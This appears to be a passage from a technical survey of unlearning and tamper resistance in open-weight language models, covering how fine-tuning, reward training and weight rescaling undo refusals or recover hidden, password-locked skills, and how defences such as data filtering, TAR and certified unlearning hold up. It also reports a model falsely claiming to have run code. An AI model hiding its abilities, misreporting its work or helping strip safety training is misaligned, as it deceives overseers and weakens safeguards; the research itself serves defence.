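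An empty model also needs 20 bits for ten random facts. But learning them teaches it nothing about other facts, so it still needs 2 bits for a new answer, and its EDL is zero. A model can memorise a whole list of random card numbers with an EDL of about zero. EDL therefore suits skills, where practice on some problems helps with others, but it cannot replace the counting bound for deleted text.

Donoway and colleagues also warn against assuming that a yes-or-no label can never settle more than one bit of uncertainty. Suppose that 1,000 rules are equally likely and only one of them says "yes" to a certain input. A "yes" identifies the rule and removes about 10 bits at once. But it comes up only once in 1,000 times, and the label provides just 0.011 bits on average. A teacher who knows the rule could choose an input that singles it out, in which case the choice of input carries most of the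 information. The counting bound allows for this because it counts whole examples, questions included. (The formal proposition in the paper does not cover the 1,000 rules. It assumes that only one rule fits the label and that the rules are spread evenly over the labels, so there can be only as many rules as labels.)

*Bits That Count* applies EDL to several model families on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from one example are enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance.

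Counting trained parameters leads to a similar conclusion. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closes up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that closing 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits.

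### The shortest program that does the task

A skill has no agreed list of possible values, so C is unknown and the counting bound cannot be applied directly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, start from the performance the attacker wants. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of at least δ on task T when it can use the model's weights θ:

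C(T_δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ}.

No algorithm can compute this minimum in general. The researchers therefore build working programs and measure them, and the shortest one they find is an upper estimate. They write the programs in Python and do not count standard software libraries. They use three kinds of program:

- One contains training examples, which the program unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model. The model itself compresses the examples, so text it already predicts well takes little space.
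- Another contains the finished weights of a small adapter.
- The third contains a compressed prompt, with worked examples or an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights alone.

The researchers compared models after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, with the same models after post-training, which prepares them for use. The tasks were school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions.

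| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, pretrained | Mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, pretrained | Mathematics | 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, pretrained | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo3 7B, pretrained | Mathematics | 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) | Best reached |
| Olmo3 7B, pretrained | Instructions | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 megabytes) | Best reached |
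| SmolLM3 3B, pretrained | Mathematics | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) | Best reached |
| SmolLM3 3B and Olmo3 7B, post-trained | Mathematics and instructions | About 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) | Close to the best reached |

BLEU measures a translation's overlap with reference translations. Without any added program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on mathematics, so half a kilobyte greatly improved the biggest one's score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits hardly improved the scores. The paper's conclusion gives this length as "less than a kilobyte", slightly below the figure in its results. Post-training also included training data for both tasks, which may explain part of the fall.

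All of these figures are upper estimates, and a shorter program may exist in every case. They can show that recovering a skill takes little information, but not that it requires a lot. For example, the 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 is about the size of three billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably stores an entire fine-tuned model. The mathematics data set takes up only 3 × 10⁷ bits, or about 4 megabytes. If the training run is reproducible, a program that contains the data and repeats the run would produce the same model and be less than a thousandth as long.

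Program length also doesn't measure how much work it takes to find the program. The researchers had full access to training data when they searched, and an attacker without such data might not find the 545 bytes that unlock the model's mathematical ability. But once someone has found them, anyone can copy them.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure to judge whether releasing a model's weights makes a dangerous task easier. They define the information a model contains about a task as C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), which is how much shorter the program for the task can be when the model is available. A low value would mean that the release adds little. But nobody can estimate the first term well, because that would require finding the shortest program that does the task without any pretrained model. An upper bound on the second term cannot show that the difference is low either, since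 the shortest program that uses the model may be much shorter than the bound.

### Models that refuse, and models that hide what they can do

A safety-tuned model still has the knowledge behind a dangerous answer, so the attacker only has to change whether the model answers. In principle, the choice between answering and refusing takes at most one bit of information to specify, so the counting bound offers no protection.

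In 2023, papers by Yang, Qi, Lermen, Zhan and their colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a small amount of data could undo the safety training of the models of that time. But when a model gives a harmful answer after training on harmful examples, the knowledge may have come from the original model or from the examples, as Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

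Researchers built password-locked models to be certain that the models had a hidden ability. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them without the password. The main tasks were coding, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and the MMLU exam questions.

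On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that whole solutions are more informative than single-letter answers. This is consistent with the number of bits supplied, since a few hundred answers to four-choice questions supply several hundred bits, about as much as one worked solution of several hundred characters.

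Poor demonstrations worked less well. Models trained on Llama 7B's answers did better than Llama 7B but fell short of their hidden ability, however many answers the attacker used. The answers apparently elicit some of the hidden ability, but the model also learns some of their errors.

Unlocking spread to problems unlike those in the training data. After 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, the models also recovered their performance in the other areas. For models that had been locked on both coding and mathematics, training on one also improved the other. Transfer often worked even when each area had its own password, although on MMLU it varied by subject. It worked poorly when the demonstrations came from an area that the researchers had never locked. An attacker therefore needs good examples from only some of the suppressed material.

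An attacker without demonstrations may still be able to recognise a correct answer. They can then use reinforcement learning, which has the model try a problem many times and rewards the successful attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and code criticism when the locked model imitated a reasonably capable model. In mathematics, the model imitating Pythia-1B rarely found a correct solution, and training worked much less well. A model that produced random tokens never improved.

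The starting point matters because the information in a right-or-wrong reward depends on how often the model succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its reward carries at most the binary entropy h(p), which is 0.011 bits when p is 0.1%. One of the methods used 32,000 attempts. At a constant success rate of 0.1%, the rewards would have supplied at most 365 bits, and if no attempt succeeded, they would have supplied none.

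Reinforcement learning is less reliable than training on good demonstrations, but it can work with a much smaller change to the model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 91% on the same school mathematics benchmark by training 13 numbers, or 208 bits. Training on demonstrations needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same score. Demonstrations also teach the model their wording and style, which requires a larger change than learning from a reward alone. The attacker may need a great many attempts to find the right 208 bits.

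Password locks may be easier to undo than other kinds of hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of theirs by fine-tuning models that already had the ability. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterward. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced "circuit-broken" models, which resist elicitation more strongly than password-locked ones. In a summary of their results, Hofstätter and colleagues report that only fine-tuning and training against refusals revealed the hidden ability on open-ended coding problems.

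### Why refusals are easy to reverse

Even harmless training data can weaken refusals. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) cites the early paper by Qi and colleagues for this, along with a 2025 attack by Xie and others that used only ten harmless examples. It also builds on 2025 work by Ji and others, who described a "rebound" in which fine-tuned models return towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further.

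Huang and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of a safe reply, S, changes during a small training step. In the simplest case, where each reply consists of one word and training on one prompt has the same effect on all, the change is proportional to

S(1 − S) · [−S·A + (1 − S)·B + D].

A measures how concentrated the model's safe replies are. It is the sum of their squared probabilities, where each probability is conditional on the reply being safe, so it equals 1 if the model's safe replies are all identical. B is the same quantity for unsafe replies. D measures how strongly the new training data favour safe replies over unsafe ones. The researchers call D the driving force, and A and B the rebound force.

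Suppose 95% of replies are safe and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten words, so that B is 0.1. The rebound force is −0.945 if all refusals use the same word, and −0.09 if they are also spread evenly over ten words. Refusals that share the same wording should therefore be easier to remove.

Unlike the force of a spring, the rebound force acts only during training. If the new data match the model's current replies, D cancels the rebound exactly and S does not change. The formula does not imply that stronger safety tuning is always easier to reverse. When unsafe replies contribute little to the rebound, its effect on S is greatest at S = 2/3 and disappears as S approaches 1.

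The researchers tested these predictions on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, using base models to avoid the effects of earlier safety tuning. They trained the Llama and Gemma models on safe replies and then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Models that they had trained to misbehave also recovered after brief training on good replies.

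Models whose safe replies followed a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied replies, even when the second stage of training used only harmless instructions. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that deleted names were harder to recover when unlearning used many rewordings of each question. In both cases, the change was easier to undo when the training followed one narrow pattern.

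Huang and colleagues used a third stage to test whether the first had a lasting effect. They selected models whose safety had returned to its original level and trained them on safe replies again. Models with a longer first stage learned faster, although all started from about the same score. The same happened with misbehaviour and with positive or negative film reviews. Two models that behave alike can therefore need different amounts of training, because one has learned the behaviour before.

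These experiments are consistent with the theory but do not test it directly, because nobody can measure the two forces in a model of this size. The theory also assumes that the way training on one text affects another stays roughly stable. Huang and colleagues do not claim this holds for industrial-scale training.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use such differences to detect hidden behaviour. They train a random fraction of an adapter's parameters and divide the resulting behaviour score by the score after training all of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but only under prompts that are hard to find. Training 5% of the parameters on examples of this behaviour gave a ratio of 0.64. The ratio was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours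 that the same search for prompts had not found.

The contrast disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, because the model could then learn any of the three behaviours. The contrast also reflects how easily training finds a behaviour, since even 5% of an adapter can usually hold far more bits than a simple switch requires. Some behaviours may be harder to learn for reasons other than being new to the model.

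### Between a switch and a deleted text

| Target | What the weights still contain | What the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a safety-tuned model | The knowledge behind the answer | At most about one bit in principle |
| Suppressed skill | Most or all of the skill | Unknown minimum; half a kilobyte was enough for large gains in some pretrained models |
| Skill the model never learned | Related abilities | Unknown minimum, which depends on what the related abilities provide |
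| Random text of C bits, partly erased | I(W;T) bits | About C − I(W;T) bits for reliable recovery |
| Random text of C bits, fully erased | Nothing about the text | About C bits for reliable recovery |

Only the last two rows give a minimum that grows with the target. A random string has no structure, so the model's other knowledge cannot replace the missing bits. Skills, however, are highly structured. A model that can no longer solve equations may still retain arithmetic, algebraic notation and many worked examples, and a short instruction might be enough to combine them.

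A removed skill's place in the table therefore depends on how the developer removed it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), an early experiment, trained small models to write stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The researchers compared these models with a control that had never seen a twist. At the lower of two learning rates, none of the deletion methods removed a meaningful amount of the information about twists from the models' internal activations, and the higher rate removed somewhat more. The models had stopped writing twists but retained much of what the skill required.

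Restoring a skill with many separate parts is more like restoring the deleted text if those parts are really gone. Donoway and colleagues compare learning such a skill to collecting a full set of coupons. If the skill has 100 equally common parts and each example teaches one at random, a model that has lost them all needs 519 examples on average to see every part, while a model that has only suppressed the skill might need one. Real skills overlap in ways this calculation ignores, and a model may be able to work out some missing parts from others.

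Task complexity could measure more precisely how much of a particular skill an unlearned model has kept. Researchers would search for the shortest program that restores the skill in the unlearned model and in a reference model retrained on only the retained data. If the shortest program they found was 500 bytes for the unlearned model and 5 megabytes for the retrained one, the unlearned model would probably have kept most of the skill. If both were 500 bytes, restoring the skill would take little information even after perfect unlearning, because the model would already have learned nearly everything the skill requires from the retained data.

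## Why low information content does not ensure slow relearning

A lower bound on the information an attacker must supply does not imply a lower bound on training time, because one update can carry many bits from the training data into the weights. A model that contains no information about a target may therefore still learn it almost at once. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that mutual information alone, even when it is zero, cannot guarantee that a released model will relearn slowly.

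### Learning a rule in one update

Their definition of recovery time starts from a fixed attack. The attack specifies which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the step size and the choice of examples. Recovery time is then

τ = min {t : average loss on the attack data after t updates ≤ ε},

where ε is a loss threshold and not an error tolerance. If the loss never gets that low, τ is infinite. A guarantee of slow recovery is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, that never exceeds τ for any model and attack it covers.

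The smallest counterexample has one weight. The model computes f(x) = wx and its developer releases it with w = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input and contains no information about how y depends on x. The attacker has examples with y = x and x = ±1. The squared loss ½(wx − y)² equals ½(w − 1)² on each of them, and its gradient at w = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 moves w to 1, where the loss is zero. Therefore, if a lower bound on the number of updates covers this case and depends only on mutual information, it can be at most one when the information is zero.

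This doesn't violate the bound on supplied information, because the attack data contain the rule. If y = −x and the alternative rule were equally likely beforehand, identifying the target takes one bit of information. The weight holds none of that information, and a single example supplies all of it.

A long target can also be learned in one update. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, and each weight is its answer to one yes-or-no question, coded as +1 or −1. All the weights start at zero. If the loss is summed over the questions, one step of size 1 on the full list sets every weight to the correct answer, so the attacker supplies 1,000 bits in one update. The bound on bits gives a minimum number of updates only if each update can use a limited amount of data. At ten answers per update, learning all 1,000 takes 100 updates.

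The definition of τ uses the loss on the attacker's own examples, so learning the material anew from those examples counts as recovery. This definition suits a developer who wants to slow an attacker who already has the material.

### One function at many speeds

Models that behave identically can train at different speeds. Suppose a model computes f(x) = abx, where a and b are its weights. Multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, the model always outputs 0 when a = 0, whether b is 1 or 10.

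An attacker then trains both versions on y = x with a step size of 0.01. The gradient for a is proportional to b, so the first update sets a to 0.01b and the product ab to 0.01b². The version with b = 10 reaches ab = 1 and learns the rule in one update. The version with b = 1 reaches only ab = 0.01 and needs about 150 updates to reach 0.9. A third version, with a = b = 0, also outputs 0 everywhere, but both of its gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes it. Before training, none of the three versions contains any information about the rule.

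Rosati and colleagues prove in general that changing a model's weights without changing its function preserves whatever information its outputs carry about a target. If the change is reversible, the weights also keep the same information about the training data. But the change alters gradient descent. If an invertible matrix A transforms the weights, training the transformed model is equivalent to training the original with every gradient multiplied by A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ. For example, scaling one block of weights by α and another by 1/α has the same effect as multiplying their original gradients by α⁻² and α², respectively.

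A guarantee based only on information gives the same number to every such version of a model, so it has to hold for the fastest one:

B ≤ min over function-preserving changes g of τ(version g of the model).

The one-weight example shows that this ceiling is as low as one update for some models with zero information, though it could still be high if every version were slow to relearn. The theorem rules out guarantees based on mutual information alone, but it does not rule out guarantees that also restrict how the attack can proceed.

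Language models can be rescaled in this way because of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token and uses only their dot products. Multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α leaves those products unchanged. An attacker can do this in one pass over the weights, without any data.

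Rosati and colleagues tested rescaling on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after making the model unlearn two of four news topics. Accuracy on those topics had fallen from 91.7% to 53.4%, about what guessing gives. In one run, recovery took 280 updates at the original scale and 25 after rescaling with α = 32. They tried three step sizes and report the best, which was the largest in both cases. An even larger step might have sped up the unscaled model too, so the effect of rescaling may be smaller than the elevenfold difference suggests.

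The same experiment shows why slow recovery is poor evidence of removal. Over three runs, the unlearned model took 252 updates on average, while the same pretrained model without any training on the news topics took only 75. The comparison is rough because the untaught model also did much worse on the two retained topics (34% against 96%).

Some of the differences in speed are due to the attacker's step size. In another experiment, the researchers attached a news classifier to a frozen language model, Pythia-160M, and set one of the classifier's matrices to zero so that the output carried exactly zero information about the topic. The attacker trained only that matrix. The researchersLikewise scaled the frozen matrix that fed into it by a factor s. The median recovery took one update at s = 1, 31 at s = 0.0625, and 306 at s = 0.02. At s = 0.015, no run recovered within 500 updates. Yet dividing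 the step size by s² restores the fast trajectory exactly, so the slow versions offer no protection against an attacker who tunes the step size.

### All the information and no head start

A model can also contain all the information about an example and recover no faster than a model that never saw it. Rosati and colleagues construct a case with a single weight θ, which starts at zero and is itself the model's prediction. One harmful example has a label Y of +1 or −1 with equal odds, and all other examples have the label 0. Each training update moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the current label. If k harmless updates follow the harmful one, the final weight is

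θ = η(1 − η)ᵏ · Y.

Its sign gives Y exactly, whatever k is, so the weight always holds the full bit.

Take η = 0.5, and let the attacker fine-tune on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1 until the loss ½(θ − Y)² is at most 0.01. If the harmful example came last in training, θ starts halfway to Y and recovery takes 12 updates. If ten harmless updates followed it, θ is about 0.0005 times Y and recovery takes 19. A model that never saw the example also takes 19. But an attacker who looks at the weight instead of training it learns Y immediately. (Real weights have limited precision, so enough harmless updates would eventually round the trace to zero.)

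On Pythia-160M, the researchers moved a block of target training to different positions in a stream of ordinary text. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. For news classification, recovery time dropped sharply when the block was near the end, while the trend for text generation was weaker. These runs confirm that order affects recovery speed, but the researchers didn't measure how much information the weights held.

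### Models that never read the material

The most prominent test of information removal filters the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They measured the models' knowledge with the biology questions of WMDP.

Their filter began with a list of technical terms. The strict version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those labeled harmless. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

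They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred updates. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text.

The bound on supplied information cannot explain this resistance. The answers to all 1,273 four-choice questions in the benchmark amount to 2,546 bits, and the attack text could hold many thousands of times more. If the models were slow to learn, the cause must be how training used the text.

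Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores. Here missing information does explain the lack of improvement, because unrelated text does not contain the answers.

Filtering removes facts from a model but leaves its ability to use them. When O'Brien and colleagues placed a research abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

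### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues call the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". To test this claim, they rescaled the query and key weights of the released unfiltered and strictly filtered models, then fine-tuned all the weights with plain gradient descent. They trained on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions, once each, in 293 updates, and held out another 100 for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, which differed only in the order of the training questions.

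| Model | Scale α | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Median updates to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model brought its training accuracy level with the unfiltered model's. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered model at its original scale. The researchers conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for the choice of scale, though they later limit this conclusion to these runs and this number of updates.

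The data support only the narrower conclusion. Training accuracy covers questions whose answers the attacker has just supplied, so scores of 69.3% and 68.9% show that the two models can absorb supplied answers equally fast. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0%, still short of the other model's 60.0%. Rescaling closed about three fifths of the original 14.7-point gap.

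The remaining six-point gap may be sampling error. It amounts to six questions out of 100, and the sampling error on a 100-question score is about five points. All three runs used the same 100 questions, so averaging over runs does not reduce that error. The narrowing of the gap may also be sampling error.

A more basic problem is that the comparison sets a sped-up filtered model against an unfiltered model at its original scale. The researchers' own ceiling argument requires comparing the fastest version of each. They did not run the unfiltered model at α = 8 or any other scale above 1, and if it also became faster, the advantage of filtering would return. The slowed unfiltered model is also weak evidence that scale can imitate filtering, because an attacker could undo the scaling by multiplying the weights by 24 before starting.

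Some of the filtered model's gain in the rescaling experiment may come from test-taking tricks it learned from the training questions, because the experiment used the full benchmark, including questions that can be answered without knowing biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, about what the unscaled filtered model scored on the held-out questions. They set aside 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A model that learned to answer those 405 correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about 49% with no knowledge of biology.

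The two studies also ran different attacks, one training on documents for thousands of updates and the other on exam questions for 293. Still, the challenge exposes a weakness in the original result. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate in all four of their fine-tuning runs on each model, and a model that resists relearning at one learning rate and scale may not resist it at another. A convincing test would repeat their long attack on both models at many scales and learning rates, and score the models on questions without listed options, which rule out multiple-choice shortcuts.

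Rescaling does not weaken filtering against attackers who lack the removed material, because it can make a model learn faster but cannot create information the model never contained. The dispute concerns only attackers who have the material and want the model to learn it.

### Why relearning reverses some changes first

If information does not determine how fast a model relearns, something about the weights and the training process must. *Deep Ignorance* compares whole models, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks for the cause in individual directions of a model's internal activations. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most across the forget set. A few of these components account for most of the variation. In its experiments, unlearning changed mainly these strong components, and relearning often reversed more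 than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along weak components.

Their theory gives a formula for the share of the change that t updates reverse:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the component and c is a constant that includes the step size. When a strong component has recovered 99%, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered 4.5%, and it needs 100 times as many updates to catch up.

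Such a formula can be derived from linear regression. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variances σ₁² and σ₂². Each gradient descent update with step size η multiplies the error in a weight by 1 − ησ², where σ² is the variance of that weight's input. After t updates, the recovered share is 1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵗ, which is close to 1 − exp(−ησ²t) when the steps are small.

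A language model is not a linear regression, so the derivation needs several assumptions:

- The activations change linearly with the weights during the attack, as they would in an infinitely wide network.
- An update moves all directions of the activations equally easily.
- The attacker's data vary along the same components as the forget set.
- The gradients of the loss line up with those components.

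Even with these assumptions, the main proof has a gap. It shows that the average squared gradient along a component is proportional to σ², which determines how large the updates are but not how fast they bring the component back to its old value. If an update moved every direction equally easily, an attack that pulled the activations towards their original values would reverse the change along all components at the same rate. An appendix gives a better argument, essentially the regression calculation, for a single linear layer, where the speed depends on the curvature of the loss.

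The researchers built an unlearning method on the theory. It removes the average activation and the strongest components from the calculation of the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into weak components. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test. Adding it to a strong baseline that already filters common components out of the updates lowered accuracy after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6% on cybersecurity questions, from 29.7% to 26.4% on biology questions and from 39.4% to 30.9% on dates of historical events. The original model scored between 57.6% and 68.4%, and guessing gives 25%.

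A control experiment removed the same number of medium-strength or random components instead. After the attack, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as the baseline. This is good evidence that the strong components in particular matter. The biology results also support this, but the held-out part of that set has only about 29 questions, so a three-point difference amounts to about one question.

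Another attack trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. This is a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because someone who has the original model has no need to attack. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions returned to 58.6% for a model unlearned by gradient ascent, while it reached 35.8% for the baseline and 28.7% for the new method.

These results support the claim that changes to weak components last longer. They don't confirm the exponential formula, since many other formulas would put the components in the same order. Changing weak components also isn't the only way to achieve robustness. The researchers' full results include the same baseline with sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that makes a model's loss less sensitive to small weight changes. After the attack, that combination had 28.5% accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, lower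 than the baseline with the researchers' own method, although they write that their method gave the lowest accuracy of any configuration.

The formula also depends on the attacker's choices, as the rescaling theorem would suggest. In the regression example, recording x₂ in units ten times smaller multiplies its values by ten and its variance by 100. If w₂ shrinks by a factor of ten to compensate, the predictions stay the same, but the error in w₂ now disappears 100 times as fast. An attacker can get the same effect by using an optimiser that takes larger steps along weak components. These components therefore resist ordinary gradient descent, but a guarantee would have to cover other optimisers too.

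### Defences that target the training process

Some developers try to make the training itself fail. The best-known early attempt is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied to Llama 3 8B in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). In each of 750 rounds during development, TAR simulates attacks by fine-tuning the current model on harmful material for 64 updates, and measures how well they worked. It then adjusts the weights from before the attacks so that the next ones work less well. A second term in the loss preserves the model's other abilities.

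The result depended on the training objective. When the researchers trained the model to maximize the simulated attacker's loss, it learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few updates, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Training for high entropy, meaning predictions spread as evenly as possible across tokens, eventually held the attacker back for all 64 updates.

The table shows accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions after unlearning and after further fine-tuning, averaged over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for the other subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 updates. RMU is included for comparison.

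| Subject | No defence | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% |

TAR lowered scores on general exam questions by about 11 points on average. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-tuned model. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that robustness varied against attacks that train only a small set of added weights, and against attacks with some learning rates outside the range used in the rehearsals.

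O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because Qi and colleagues in 2024, and Che and colleagues in 2025, had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. Rosati and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zloczower and others on why defences of this type fail against attackers who adapt to them. Rehearsing attacks can protect a model only against similar attacks, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of updates for relearning under other attacks.

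A more recent approach tries to weaken the attacker's gradients directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, consider a developer who wants to stop a model from learning something it does not yet know. They prove that one small update of size η raises a score for the forbidden capability by at most

η · L · ‖g‖ + a term of order η²,

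where L limits how steeply the score can change and g is the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the capability. Unlearning can make the score low and still leave g large.

The preliminary experiment used a Qwen3.5-2B model that had learned about all but 20 of TOFU's invented authors. After standard unlearning on a few facts about each missing author, the model was fine-tuned on other facts about the same people. Its score for reproducing this second set of facts rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU. Because the model had never learned about these authors, the gains came from new learning, which low scores at release did not prevent.

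The researchers next looked for the parts of the network that learn the new facts. They trained a disposable copy on the first set of facts and ranked the channels (individual units within a layer) by how much their activity changed. The ranking correlated at 0.62 with the changes during the later attack. Blocking the gradients of the top 10% of channels reduced the attacker's gain by only 24%.

The full defence pushes the inputs of the sensitive units far into the negative range, where common ReLU-type activation functions are flat and pass on almost no gradient. Li and colleagues report that, on both WMDP and TOFU, models treated this way resist fine-tuning better than models treated with existing unlearning methods.

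Limiting the gradient comes closer to guaranteeing slow relearning than limiting information does, because it restricts the attack's progress. But the formula covers only one update, and g can grow after that. The size of g also depends on scale. In the two-weight model, raising b from 1 to 10 makes the gradient ten times as large without changing any output. Scale doesn't affect a gradient of exactly zero, as in the version with a = b = 0, which gradient descent never moves. But an attacker who has the weights can set b to 1 by hand and then learn the rule in one update of size 1.

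## Guarantees measured against a model that never saw the material

A defence that slows one kind of training can fail against another. A developer can instead try to prove that attacking the unlearned model works hardly better than attacking a model that never saw the deleted material. Methods with such a proof are called certified unlearning.

Let W be the weights after unlearning and W₀ the weights of the reference model. Both are random, because training and unlearning involve chance. A method has a certificate at level κ if, for every forget set it covers and every set O of possible weights,

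P(W ∈ O) ≤ e^κ · P(W₀ ∈ O) and P(W₀ ∈ O) ≤ e^κ · P(W ∈ O).

At κ = 0 the two distributions are identical, and at κ = 0.01 the probability of any outcome differs between them by a factor of at most about 1.01. Papers usually write ε for κ, but that ε is unrelated to the attacker's error tolerance. The inequality comes from differential privacy, where it must hold for any two data sets that differ in one record.

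*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows the reference to be any model produced by a procedure without access to the forget set. It mostly uses a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning step, including the noise. Under this definition, overwriting every weight with random numbers would earn a perfect certificate, so the certificate does not guarantee that the model is still useful.

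### From weights to attacks

An attack here is any procedure that starts from the weights, whether it sends a million prompts, fine-tunes the model or does both. Once the attack's own random choices are fixed, it succeeds for some weights and fails for the rest. The certificate applies to the set of weights for which it succeeds. Averaging over the random choices gives

P(success against W) ≤ e^κ · P(success against W₀).

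An attacker who has only the reference model guesses the deleted 16-digit number with probability 10⁻¹⁶. At κ = 0.01, the unlearned weights raise this probability to at most 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁶, however many prompts the attacker sends. By a standard result, the weights then hold at most κ²/2 nats of information about the number, or 0.00007 bits.

The inequality holds even if the attacker has outside knowledge. An attacker who knows the first six digits does better against both models, and the bound on the ratio still holds. It fails if the attacker has a copy of the original model, because the certificate covers only the weights after deletion. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) points out that comparing the models before and after a deletion can reveal information about the deleted or the retained data. A model trained with differential privacy from the start avoids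 this risk because its developer never has to release a second version.

The same inequality applies to recovery time. At κ = 0.01, if 10% of fine-tuning runs on the reference reach the attacker's loss threshold within 100 updates, at most 10.1% of runs on the unlearned model do. But if the reference learns the material in a single update, as the one-weight model of Rosati and colleagues does, the unlearned model may too. The certificate limits the attacker's advantage over fine-tuning the reference, but it does not guarantee a minimum relearning time.

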